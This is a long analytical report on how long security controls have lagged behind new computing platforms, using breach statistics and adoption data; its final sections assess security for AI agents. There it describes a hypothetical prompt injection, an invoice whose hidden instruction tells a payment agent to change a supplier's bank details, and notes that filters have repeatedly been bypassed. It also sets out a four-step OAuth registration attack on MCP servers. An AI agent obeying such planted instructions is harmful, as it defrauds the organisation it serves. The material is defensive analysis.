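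The mobile row for "safe by default" leaves out the anti-spyware modes, which Apple and Google keep off by default on purpose.

### The overall range

Security controls became available 0 to 17 years after a platform's launch. They took 0 to 34 years to become safe by default and 0 to 34 years to reach majority coverage, and some still haven't done either. Relative to the year the platform reached half adoption, controls became available anywhere from 7 years before to 12 years after. Safe defaults and majority coverage each arrived anywhere from 5 years before to 25 years after.

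The median is more useful for planning than ranges this wide. The preceding sections date 26 controls by the first marker, counting the iPhone's and Android's separately, and the median control became available 3 to 6.5 years after launch. For "safe by default" there are 16 controls, including those that have not reached it yet, and the median is 7 to 9 years. For majority coverage there are also 16, with a median of roughly 8 to 12 years. The lower figure in each pair uses the earliest plausible date for every control, and the higher figure uses the latest.

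Phones lower these medians because they account for half of the 26 controls, and phone makers built several of those in from the start. Without phones, the median wait for a control to become available barely changes, at 4 to 7 years, but the median wait for a safe default rises to at least 13 years.

### Did the lags get shorter?

The first control on each platform arrived sooner. The web got encryption four years after its launch, and cloud customers also waited four years for separate logins. The first Android phone had a sandbox, and Docker limited root's powers after one year.

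The slowest controls show no such improvement. The container ranges look short partly because Docker came out only 13 years ago, which limits any finished lag for a container control to 13 years, compared with 35 for a web control.

A fairer test is to give every platform the same 13 years and count the controls that were safe by default by then. On the web, neither of the two controls was, though parameterised queries may have missed the cutoff by only a year. The count was one or two out of three on the cloud, two out of four on containers, and all seven on phones. Phones are the exception, and there is little sign of steady progress from one platform to the next.

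Similar access controls took about as long to arrive for containers as for the cloud, but customers had far less time to prepare because they adopted containers so quickly. Amazon's customers got separate logins with their own permissions 4 to 5 years after the cloud's launch, which was 6 to 7 years before half of large European firms used the cloud. Kubernetes had role-based access, which does much the same job, 4 years after Docker's launch. That was somewhere between 2 years before and 1 year after half of organisations used containers.

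### What published estimates measure

Most published lags end on a date that users of the platform would hardly have noticed. One investor counts about 14 years from the launch of Amazon's cloud to the founding of Wiz, before Wiz had sold anything. The lag to the same date is 3 years if counted from 2017, when half of large European firms used the cloud. The longer figure suits the investor, which funds young companies, because it implies that the leading AI security company has yet to be founded. That implication may still be correct.

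In *Agentic Decompression Sickness*, Rebholz warns companies that they "can't afford to wait 15+ years" for the security of AI agents to mature. The article appears on the website of Evoke Security, which sells such security, and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Rebholz says that every earlier computing revolution gave security teams 20 to 30 years to catch up, and that the cloud took about 20. But the dates he gives for the cloud, from the mid-2000s to the founding of Wiz in 2020, span about 15 years.

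Rebholz counts a lag of about 30 years for personal computers, from the mid-1980s to 2013, when a Gartner analyst coined the term "endpoint detection and response" for software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. CrowdStrike, a leading seller of this software, had been founded two years earlier. Antivirus products had been on sale since about 1987, so the lag is only about two years if it ends with them instead.

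The article compares those 20 to 30 years with AI agents: "Agents gave us two." But the 20 to 30 years are how long security took to mature, while the two years are how long agents took to spread, counted from the launch of the programming tool Cursor in 2023. By Rebholz's own dates, the cloud took about ten years to become mainstream, and Wiz followed about five years later. Comparing only adoption gives about ten years for the cloud and two for agents. That is still a large difference, but it doesn't show how long security for agents will take.

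Security companies and their investors gain from a long lag, because it suggests that customers need something new, while platform owners gain from a short one. Amazon's statement that new storage buckets have always been private implies a lag of zero, which is as accurate as the investor's figure of 14 years.

### SQL injection in Verizon's reports

Market dates show when someone offered protection. If breach records agree with those dates, breaches of a given kind should become rarer as the control against them spreads. SQL injection is the best case to test because Verizon's investigators reported it separately for several years around 2010, which is when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks such attacks peaked.

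Verizon (2011) reported that SQL injection fell from 25% of hacking breaches in 2009 to 14% in 2010, and from 89% of all stolen records to 24%. *How to Read and Act on the 2011 Verizon Data Breach Investigations*, a guide from the research firm Securosis (Rich, 2011), notes that the number of breaches Verizon studied rose from 141 to 761. The smaller shares therefore may not mean that the problem was nearly solved.

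Verizon attributed 381 of the 761 breaches to hacking, and 14% of 381 is about 53. For 2009, SQL injection could have played a part in at most 35 of the 141 breaches, even if all of them involved hacking. The table compares the two years.

| Measure | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches studied | 141 | 761 |
| SQL injection as a share of hacking breaches | 25% | 14% |
| Breaches involving SQL injection | At most 35 | About 53 |
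| Total records stolen | 144 million | 4 million |
| SQL injection as a share of stolen records | 89% | 24% |
| Records stolen in breaches involving SQL injection | About 128 million | About 1 million |

The number of SQL injection breaches thus rose by at least half in 2010, while the number of records stolen in them fell by about 99%, so whether the problem grew or shrank depends on the measure. Verizon warned that it was "not as though SQL injection is disappearing".

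The rise in the count doesn't prove that SQL injection was spreading either. Many of the extra cases came from the US Secret Service and involved crimes against small businesses, in which thieves took control of shop and restaurant tills remotely or attached devices to cash machines to copy customers' cards. Rich notes that nobody could tell whether criminals had found new targets or the Secret Service was paying more attention to these crimes. Either way, the added cases reduced every other method's share of the total. Rich thinks that without them SQL injection would probably have stayed among the three most common methods.

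The 2010 and 2011 figures can't show whether SQL injection became more or less common, because each covers a different group of breaches. The 14% for 2010 was a share of hacking breaches, or about 7% of all 761 breaches. In 2011, SQL injection played a part in 13% of the roughly 90 breaches that Verizon investigated itself, according to Dark Reading's *New Verizon Breach Data Shows Outside Threat Dominated 2011* (2012). Hunt's *5 interesting security trends* reproduces a table from the full report that puts the share at 8%, but only for larger organisations.

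The mix of victims also changed. In 2011, for the first time, Verizon investigated more breaches outside the United States than inside it. Verizon had found the year before that SQL injection was more common in breaches in Asia, so the technique's share could have changed even if attackers' habits and victims' defences had not.

Other investigators got very different figures. SQL injection made up 19% of the breaches in a public database of web hacks and 60% of those in a study by the security company 7Safe, according to Dark Reading's *SQL Injections Top Attack Statistics* (2010). Verizon's December 2009 supplement attributed 18% of breaches and 79% of lost records to it, according to Dark Reading's *How Organizations Get Hacked* (2009). In Trustwave's *2013 Global Security Report* (2013), SQL injection and remote access together account for 73% of the ways criminals broke in during 2012.

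Despite these differences, most of the records list SQL injection among the leading causes of breaches in at least one year between about 2008 and 2012, more than ten years after programmers could first use parameterised queries. This supports the market evidence that harm can remain widespread long after a control becomes available. The records can't show which year the harm began to decline.

### Why yearly totals swing so much

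The total number of stolen records is an even worse guide to when computer security matured, because it can fall sharply and rebound within a year. In Verizon's reports, it fell from 361 million in 2008 to 144 million in 2009 and 4 million in 2010, then rose to 174 million in 2011.

A few very large thefts account for most of the change in the yearly totals. Rich points out that Albert Gonzalez, the leader of a group that stole payment card numbers, was responsible for tens and perhaps hundreds of millions of the records lost in those years. He was in prison by 2011, and his arrest probably lowered the 2010 total more than any security control did. Government Technology's *Hacktivism linked to 100 million compromised records in 2011* reports that political activists were behind only 3% of attacks that year, or about 26 breaches, but took more than 100 million of the 174 million records.

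Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) examined this problem in *Hype and heavy tails* with a public list of US data breaches. They used the 2,253 breaches between 2005 and September 2015 for which the list gave a number of records. Breach sizes were heavy-tailed, meaning enormous breaches are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve.

More exactly, they found that the sizes of malicious breaches fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. By their estimates, each standard deviation above the median multiplies the size by about 27, so a breach two standard deviations above it exposes more than 2 million records. The same estimates imply an average of about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median, so one or two breaches can account for most of a year's total.

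Edwards and colleagues looked for a trend by fitting several models to the data. In the simplest, the typical size and daily number of breaches stayed constant for the whole decade, and in the others they could rise or fall along increasingly complicated curves. The team then compared the models using a standard score that favours a close fit and penalises complexity. The constant model scored best for both size and number, among accidental as well as malicious breaches. It also scored best when they looked only at breaches of 500,000 records or more.

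They then used the constant model to simulate 10,000 sets of yearly totals. The number of stolen records grew nearly fourfold or more from one year to the next in 17.6% of cases, although the underlying risk had not changed. The number of breaches rose by 62% or more in 14% of cases. These thresholds match the increases the security company Symantec reported for 2013, after a correction for one breach that turned out to be much smaller than first thought.

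Verizon's totals moved far more than that, falling 36-fold and then rising more than 40-fold. Edwards and colleagues did not model Verizon's cases, so chance may not explain the whole swing. The changing caseload and Gonzalez's imprisonment probably contributed. Their result also doesn't prove that security failed to improve, because a modest improvement could go unnoticed in data this erratic. Because people used the internet more in 2015 than in 2005, a constant number of breaches might mean that the risk per user was falling, as Jardine argued.

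Still, it is hard to date security controls from breach totals in the decade studied. That decade included the peak of SQL injection, the arrival of safer defaults for database queries, and the first decade of the cloud and of smartphones, but none of these produced a visible trend in the number or size of breaches.

Trackers also disagree about the total for a single year. For 2011, Verizon's *2011 Was the Year of the 'Hacktivist'* counted 174 million stolen records in 855 breaches, its second-highest total since 2004. Risk Based Security counted 368 million and called it the highest total ever, in an announcement that InfoSec News (2012) circulated. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2011 Data Breaches* (2011) counted 30.4 million, but only for the United States and only for records useful to identity thieves. The highest figure is about 12 times the lowest.

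Adding a contributor can change the count for a past year. Verizon first counted 285 million stolen records for 2008, then raised the total to 361 million when it added the Secret Service's cases, according to a report on the BreachExchange mailing list.

Many breaches have no record count. Risk Based Security didn't know the number for a third of the incidents it listed. In 2013 Verizon almost entirely stopped reporting the number of lost records. Securosis' *How to Use the 2013 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* welcomed the decision because only 15% of confirmed breaches had anything close to a measurable figure.

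### What the reports show about cloud and mobile

Breach reports help less with the later platforms because investigators usually sort breaches by the attacker's method, not by platform. The latest figures are in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces a report on 2025 data. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches. For the first time in the report's 19 editions, this was more common than using stolen credentials.

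The closest figure for the cloud is that 48% of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier, up 60% from the year before. Third parties include cloud providers, but also payroll firms and the makers of file transfer software. The increase could come from attacks on cloud accounts or from companies relying on more suppliers of every kind, and the announcement doesn't separate the two.

Misconfiguration, the typical cloud failure, is hard to track partly because it was common in Verizon's cases long before most companies used the cloud. In 2010, attackers exploited only five patchable software flaws across 381 hacking breaches. Nearly all the other attacks took advantage of poor configuration or a system's normal functions. A high share of misconfigurations today would therefore not show that the cloud had made things worse.

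The mobile figure concerns fraud. Attackers who used fake text messages and phone calls succeeded 40% more often than those who used email. Sandboxing and store review were not designed to prevent this kind of deception, so the figure cannot show whether those controls matured early or late. In Verizon's own cases from 2011, nearly half of the breaches involved attacks on user devices, but the examples Dark Reading gives are desktops, laptops and payment terminals, though more than a third of American adults had a smartphone at that time. The scarcity of phones in such records is consistent with the early dates for mobile controls, but it could equally mean that criminals found more to steal on servers.

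Breach records also lag behind the breaches themselves. Outsiders, often the police, discovered 92% of the 2011 breaches, and victims took months to find out in nearly 60% of Verizon's own cases. A control that began working in January might not affect the reported number of breaches until the following year.

### What four cases can support

The four platforms' histories are related, so they provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Many containers run on rented cloud servers, and people open websites on their phones. Google helped shape the security of all four platforms through its browser, its cloud, Android and Kubernetes. Engineers also carried lessons over from earlier systems, as when Android borrowed its sandbox from time-sharing computers. If a shared influence like these made one platform's controls arrive early, it probably did the same for another's.

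These platform shifts are also famous, which could bias the lags in either direction. Writers remember the cloud partly because of breaches like Capital One's, and a search for notorious failures will turn up slow controls, which could make the lags look longer. But controls that eventually succeeded are the easiest to date, and leaving out the others could make the lags look shorter. The web's row for majority coverage looks complete because it contains only parameterised queries and HTTPS. Adding DNSSEC, which few sites use, would change that row from 19–34 years to over 35.

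Leaving out unfinished controls also makes security look faster than it is. The lag for user namespaces, for example, has lasted at least 13 years and has not ended, so statisticians would call it a censored duration. Two container controls became safe by default, one after 1 year and the other after 4 to 5, an average of about 3 years. Two more are still not safe by default after more than 13 years. Even if both became safe by default tomorrow, the average for all four would be about 8 years.

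The medians given earlier suffer less from this, because a median depends on how many controls took longer, not on how much longer they took. But each median still leaves out controls that have no entry for that marker. For example, nobody has counted how many containers use user namespaces, so that control is missing from the median for majority coverage, even though it has almost certainly not reached a majority of containers.

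Settling the matter would require a rate per unit of use, such as the number of SQL injection breaches each year per million websites with a database. Verizon's reports give a rough count of these breaches for a few years, based only on the cases its investigators and partners handled. Nobody has published a matching count of the websites at risk, or an equivalent for cloud accounts, phones or containers.

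## Why does security arrive late, and what has shortened the wait?

Past lags can predict a new platform's lag only if the same causes are present. Researchers have proposed several causes since 2001, some with much better evidence than others.

### Who pays when security fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to missing technology. The paper's best evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security.

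Higher spending therefore can't explain the American banks' better record. Other differences between the countries might explain it, but the result fits Anderson's rule that problems arise when the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. Phone manufacturers, for example, gain little from patching a phone they have already sold. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but not $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon.

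Buyers who would pay for security often can't recognise it. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares the software market to economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't check a seller's security claims either, so they won't pay extra for them, and sellers have little reason to spend money on security.

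Certification could help buyers tell the difference, but Anderson found that it often failed. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, the seller chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, so it can look for the most lenient one. Neither paper measures how many years the problem adds to a lag.

### The race for market share

A platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to leave, so a company that gets ahead early can dominate for years. Anderson calls it "perfectly rational" in such markets to release a product quickly and get it right by version 3.

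Security can also slow a platform's growth by making work harder for outside developers, whose programs attract users. Anderson and Moore conclude that platform owners commonly neglect security while building market position, then add too much later to lock customers in.

Apple was an exception to this pattern. It required code signing and store review while the iPhone still had few users. But these controls also let Apple decide which apps people could install, so they served its commercial interests from the start. The race for market share seems to delay mainly the controls that don't benefit the platform's owner commercially.

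### Late attackers and the honeymoon

Attackers, too, have reason to wait until a platform has enough users to make studying it worthwhile. Direct evidence of this is scarce, but vulnerability counts for Windows hint at it. Windows Vista had 66 known vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP, and Microsoft credited a new development process for the difference. But XP was about six years old by then, and it had 28 in its own first year.

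*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) cites these figures as a sign that people find more flaws as they get to know a system. The increase could equally reflect XP's popularity or the growing number of people looking for flaws.

Clark and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. They compared the time from each release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first interval, which they call the honeymoon, was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. Its median length was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. Ordinary bugs usually follow the opposite pattern, with engineers finding them fastest just after a release.

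After release, people took longer to find the first flaw in new code than in reused code. In 77% of releases, the first flaw found also affected an earlier version, so it had gone unnoticed until somebody knew the program well enough to find it.

The effect is modest, however. If the two intervals had the same distribution, the first would be longer about half the time. Many of the 700 releases were successive versions of the same few programs, so they are not independent. Including flaws that were already public before the new version came out lowered the median honeymoon to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the first interval was typically no longer than the second.

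A honeymoon of a few months can't directly explain lags of many years, but it can mislead people deciding whether to adopt a platform, because a lack of known flaws looks like safety. Honeymoons also vary widely, from one day to more than three years in this study. Charlie Miller broke into the iPhone within weeks of its launch, while Docker had been out for 15 months before someone published a way to break out of its containers.

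Once attackers arrive, they have an advantage. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions.) One way to reduce this advantage is a fix that removes many bugs at once, as parameterised queries did for SQL injection.

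### Why retrofits are slow

A retrofit adds security to a system already in wide use. Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to retrofits into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the extra computing that encryption needs, interruptions to service, and the need to keep working with older parts. Supporting older parts can itself create a weakness, because an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the old, insecure version. The Model Context Protocol already keeps one older method for compatibility.

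The main economic obstacle is that a security control may be worth little until others adopt it too. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models each user as comparing the cost of adopting, *c*, with a benefit, *B*(*x*), that grows with the share *x* of users who have already adopted. If the benefit to the earliest adopters is less than *c*, nobody goes first, even if everyone would gain from adopting together. Adoption sustains itself only after *x* passes the tipping point where *B*(*x*) = *c*.

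In the preferred version of the model, the benefit of adopting when a fraction *x* of users has adopted is *B*(*x*) = ln(1 + (e^*M* − 1)*x*), where *M* is the benefit when everyone has adopted. If adopting costs *c*, the tipping point is (e^*c* − 1)/(e^*M* − 1). When *M* is 3, doubling the cost from 1 to 2 raises the tipping point from about 9% of users to about 33%, so nearly four times as many people must adopt at a loss before the rest will follow.

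Controls that prove who sent a message are also hard to enforce while some senders don't use them. If Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to be from Alice, it may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her emails. Bob can't block forgeries by rejecting unsigned mail without also rejecting legitimate mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

SSH, an encrypted way to control a remote computer, avoided most of these difficulties. People use it mainly to reach their own organisation's machines, so a company that adopted it got nearly the full benefit even if no one else switched. It also worked much like the tools it replaced.

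However, waiting for others to act first explains little of the delay in the cloud. A company can require Amazon's safer metadata service on its own, yet only about half of servers enforced it six years after its release. Compatibility problems and inattention are more likely causes.

### Three protocols that are still catching up

The theory fits the internet's shared protocols better, because millions of organisations run parts of them and none can upgrade the whole.

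DNSSEC protects the system that translates website names into network addresses. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses in that system. Engineers published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997 and the current version in 2005. DNSSEC works only if the owner of a name signs its records and the server that looks up the name for a user checks the signature.

RPKI protects the routes that data takes between networks. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert or block traffic. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce it. For this to work, other networks have to reject announcements that conflict with the authorisation.

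IPv6 is a newer addressing system with room for far more devices. Although it is not a security control, its adoption shows how slowly a shared protocol can change, even when the old one is running out of addresses. Each protocol's adoption figure depends on what is counted.

| Protocol | What is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Domain names with working signatures | 7% (2025) |
| DNSSEC | Use of lookup servers that check signatures | 36% (2025) |
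| RPKI | IPv4 routes that match a signed authorisation | 60.3% (February 2026) |
| RPKI | Measurement points where networks reject conflicting routes | 26.6% (February 2026) |
| IPv6 | Google's users | 50.1% (28 March 2026) |
| IPv6 | Internet users, weighted by country | 42% (April 2026) |

The DNSSEC figures come from *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. A lookup is protected only if the name is signed and the server checks the signature, so effective coverage is lower than either figure. APNIC's chief scientist, Geoff Huston, noted in *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) that about 3.2% of lookups on one large service were for signed names and that about a third of users had servers that checked signatures. Together, these suggest that DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups 27 years after the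 first standard. According to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*, none of the largest services use it for their main domains.

Huston's explanation is that the companies that run name servers bear most of the cost and get little direct benefit. The browser usually can't tell whether anyone has checked the signature, so it has to verify the website by other means anyway.

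APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), the source of the RPKI figures, attributes the gap between them to risk. Publishing an authorisation is relatively safe, but a network that rejects routes may block legitimate traffic. Publishing has risks too. One faulty authorisation cut off North Korea's small national network, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Kentik, which sells network monitoring, also finds that routes that conflict with an authorisation rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many large networks reject them. Counting every network equally therefore understates the protection, much as counting websites understated HTTPS use.

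Engineers standardised IPv6 in 1998, and it took about 28 years to reach half adoption by Google's count. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives Google's figure and reports large national differences, from 73% in France to 10% in Spain. APNIC's worldwide figure, given in its *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), is lower and has not yet reached half.

Older providers had already invested in IPv4, the previous system, and wanted to keep earning from it, while newer ones such as Reliance Jio in India could start with IPv6. IPv4 also lasted longer than expected because devices began sharing addresses. Huston estimates that about 30 billion devices share some 3 billion IPv4 addresses.

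DNSSEC may well never protect most lookups. RPKI has better prospects because signed authorisations now cover most routes, and only the checking of routes against them is still far behind.

### What shortened the wait

The clearest evidence of what shortens the wait comes from cases where one organisation could act for everyone. Kentik reports that RPKI authorisations covered 4% of China's routes in April 2026 and 81% by July. The country's national internet registry had published them on behalf of the large providers, and its entries rose from 2,336 to 95,535. Coverage is measured from those entries, so there is little doubt that publishing them raised it. But publishing them did not make Chinese networks reject false routes. Similarly, Amazon gave every customer a basic activity log in a single day in 2017, and Apple can send patches to all the iPhones it supports.

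A changed default works similarly when it applies to existing users. When it applies only to new users, coverage grows as people replace old systems. The share of Microsoft's cloud storage that was open to the public fell by roughly half after Microsoft introduced a safer default. The timing suggests that the default helped, though customers may have closed some of the storage for other reasons. Amazon's share, which had less room to fall, hardly changed around the time Amazon introduced its own safer default.

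Evidence that legal and contractual duties shorten the wait is mixed. The cash-machine comparison supports the idea that liability changes behavior, because banks under different rules behaved differently. Card companies required online shops to use HTTPS, and HTTPS became common among those shops, but they also had their own reasons to protect card numbers. The requirement covered too few sites for HTTPS to reach the tipping point and spread to the rest of the web. According to Ozment and Schechter, there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates in 2006, while .com alone had 40 million names.

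Publicity can put pressure on suppliers even when they have no legal duty to act. Anderson and Moore describe a statistical study by Arora and colleagues, which found that suppliers fixed flaws faster when researchers disclosed them publicly. The study also found that attacks increased, although the number of reported flaws fell over time.

The case that free, automated tools shortened the wait rests mostly on HTTPS, where the evidence shows that adoption rose after such tools arrived, but not that they caused the rise. Let's Encrypt arrived within a few years of the browser warnings and the US federal mandate, and Bucknall and colleagues credit all three.

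DNSSEC shows that free tools may not be enough. It had free software, and some registries (the organisations that run domains such as .com) offered financial incentives. But *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) concludes that the economics remained unfavourable and that the design may discourage adoption.

Full automation might still increase DNSSEC adoption. Several national domains, including those of Sweden and Switzerland, now update DNSSEC's keys automatically. Most are in countries where DNSSEC was already common, so automation may not explain their high adoption. The .com registry, with 159.4 million names, would need approval from ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, before it could do the same.

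### When waiting makes sense

Some delay may be reasonable, because a control built before people understand the attacks can protect the wrong thing. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* attributes the failure of internet security protocols less to technical faults than to designers who misunderstood the risks and users' needs.

Huston's account of DNSSEC is the best example. DNSSEC confirms that a user has the right address for a website, but according to its 1997 standard, an attacker could still intercept traffic sent to that address. HTTPS requires the computer that answers to prove it belongs to the named site, so how the user got there matters much less. Website owners who adopted HTTPS without DNSSEC therefore lost relatively little protection.

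Delay can also keep a later tool from being adopted, because the first workable solution can become hard to replace. In 2012 engineers published DANE, which lets a site put its encryption key in its DNSSEC records instead of relying on a certificate company. Huston thinks it might have displaced those companies if it had appeared in the mid-1990s. By the time it arrived, browsers and websites depended on certificates, and switching was too hard.

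Some early controls do aim at the right target. Java's prepared statements separated commands from data a year before anyone publicly described SQL injection, and Android's sandbox used a method from the time-sharing era. Both limit what untrusted text or programs can do, so their designers did not have to predict a particular attack. The case for waiting is stronger for controls that depend on such a prediction.

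Delaying security can also be rational for a supplier. A company that releases an insecure product early may win the market, while the losses from breaches fall on its users or on people who never chose the product.

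## How far have security controls for AI agents come?

AI agents have been in wide use for only about two years, and security tooling has yet to catch up in most areas. Companies already sell every main kind of control for agents, but many agents come without these controls or with them switched off. Few researchers have measured how much actual agent use the controls protect.

### When did agents launch?

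Simon Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection in September 2022. People learned of the weakness then, but almost nobody was running an agent yet. AutoGPT followed in March 2023 and was one of the first agents to attract wide attention, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI released an agent that uses a web browser, but only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It added a successor to cheaper subscriptions that July.

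The lags below start in 2024, when MCP made it much easier to connect agents to other software. Agents existed earlier, just as containers existed before Docker, the starting point for the container lags. Starting from 2022 would add two years to every lag, and starting from the first mass-market agents would shorten each by a year. MCP is an imperfect marker because newer agents increasingly call tools directly, without using it.

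### How many organisations run them?

Official statistics don't yet separate agents from other AI. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees, and 55% of those with at least 250, used some kind of AI in 2025, so the shares using agents must have been lower. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them.

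In a late 2025 survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, 57% of respondents had agents in production. Like RightScale's early cloud surveys, it mostly reached people who already worked with the technology. Judging by the McKinsey figures, the share of organisations running agents was very probably below half before 2026 and may still be.

These surveys are at least about a year old, and use has grown quickly since. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for MCP, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit each time they rebuild a program.

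Counts of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, also vary widely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only for remote servers, which agents reach over the internet, and found 7,973 that answered a test message correctly.

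### What can an organisation get today?

Suppose a company's agent pays its invoices, and a fraudulent invoice contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. Six kinds of control could help:

- A guardrail filter scans the invoice before the agent reads it and blocks text that looks like an attack.
- A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools and can refuse any request to change bank details.
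- A permission prompt asks an employee to approve the change.
- An agent identity gives the agent its own account with limited rights, so that it doesn't borrow an employee's.
- A sandbox stops programs that the agent runs from reading files elsewhere on the computer.
- A log records each step, so that staff can work out afterwards what happened.

Filters and logging tools for language models were available by 2023, before MCP. Most other security controls for agents arrived in 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for permission before changing files from its first preview in February. OpenAI's Codex could run commands in a sandbox without internet access from April, and Microsoft previewed separate identities for agents in May.

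These controls differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that defences that rely on the agent to recognise an attack give no firm guarantee, because the attack may manipulate the agent itself. They also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways past filters. A gateway or sandbox applies its rules whatever the agent decides, but fixed rules can't account for context. For example, an agent allowed to read a calendar and contact a booking service could still send the service far more of the calendar than the booking requires.

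The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026.

| Category | Tools listed |
|---|---|
| Platforms that find a company's agents and watch what they do | 23 |
| Guardrail filters | 17 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 |
| Agent identity and permissions | 16 |
| Testing by simulated attack | 16 |
| Logging and audit | 13 |

This count shows how many products exist but gives little evidence of how well they work. The directory checks each entry against the seller's own website, and its laboratory tests of all 17 filters were still pending. Two of the 17 appear defunct. The owner of one stopped maintaining it in July 2026, and nobody has updated the other's code since January 2024.

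### The timeline so far

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Prompt injection gets its name |
| Mid-2023 | OWASP publishes a list of risks for applications built on language models |
| August 2024 | Cisco buys Robust Intelligence |
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 2025 | MCP gains optional authorisation |
| July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne buys Prompt Security |
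| September 2025 | F5 buys CalypsoAI, Check Point buys Lakera and CrowdStrike buys Pangea |
| November 2025 | MCP changes how agents register with servers |
| December 2025 | OWASP publishes a list of risks for agents, and Anthropic gives MCP to an industry foundation |
| February 2026 | NIST launches its AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| April 2026 | OX Security publicly disputes how MCP starts local servers |
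| July 2026 | MCP marks its first registration method for removal |

The acquisition dates come from Workbench, which also lists Cato Networks' 2025 purchase of Aim Security. Large security companies entered the cloud market through acquisitions in 2018, 12 years after Amazon opened its cloud. They entered the agent market the same way within a year of MCP's release. Larger companies now own 28 of the 102 tools in the directory.

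Guidance also came sooner for agents than for websites. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for agents on 10 December 2025, 13 months after MCP launched, with contributions from more than 100 people. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools and abuse of its identity or privileges. OWASP's first list for websites appeared 12 years after the web opened to the public. However, SQL injection attacks peaked about seven years after that list, so guidance alone may change little.

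Formal standards are at an earlier stage. According to Bucknall and colleagues, NIST's initiative had supported a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and a request for comments on agent security by October 2026. Neither is a finished standard. NIST published its container guide four years after Docker's launch. At the same interval, a guide for agents would appear in 2028.

### MCP's authorisation is already a retrofit

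MCP's designers first planned for local servers, which run on the user's own computer, so the original version did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added an authorisation framework based on OAuth, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password.

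A program normally has to register with a service before it can request access through OAuth, and its developer does this by hand. That is impractical when any of many agents might connect to any of thousands of servers. MCP therefore used dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself the first time it connects. Many servers accept such registrations from anyone, including an attacker:

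1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives their own web address as the place to send login codes.
2. The attacker sends a victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the victim's account.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of them (96.6%). Every server had at least one authentication flaw, and the researchers found 325 in total. They confirmed each flaw by hand but did not take any real user's data.

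Bucknall and colleagues cite the 96.6% as a figure for servers that implement authorisation, but it comes from a narrower sample. Of the 7,973 servers, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration, which the test needed. The researchers could fully test only 119. They had to leave out 316 because of strict company access controls, and those servers may well be safer than average. The result therefore shows that dynamic registration is nearly always faulty where outsiders can test it, but it doesn't show that 96.6% of all MCP authorisation is faulty.

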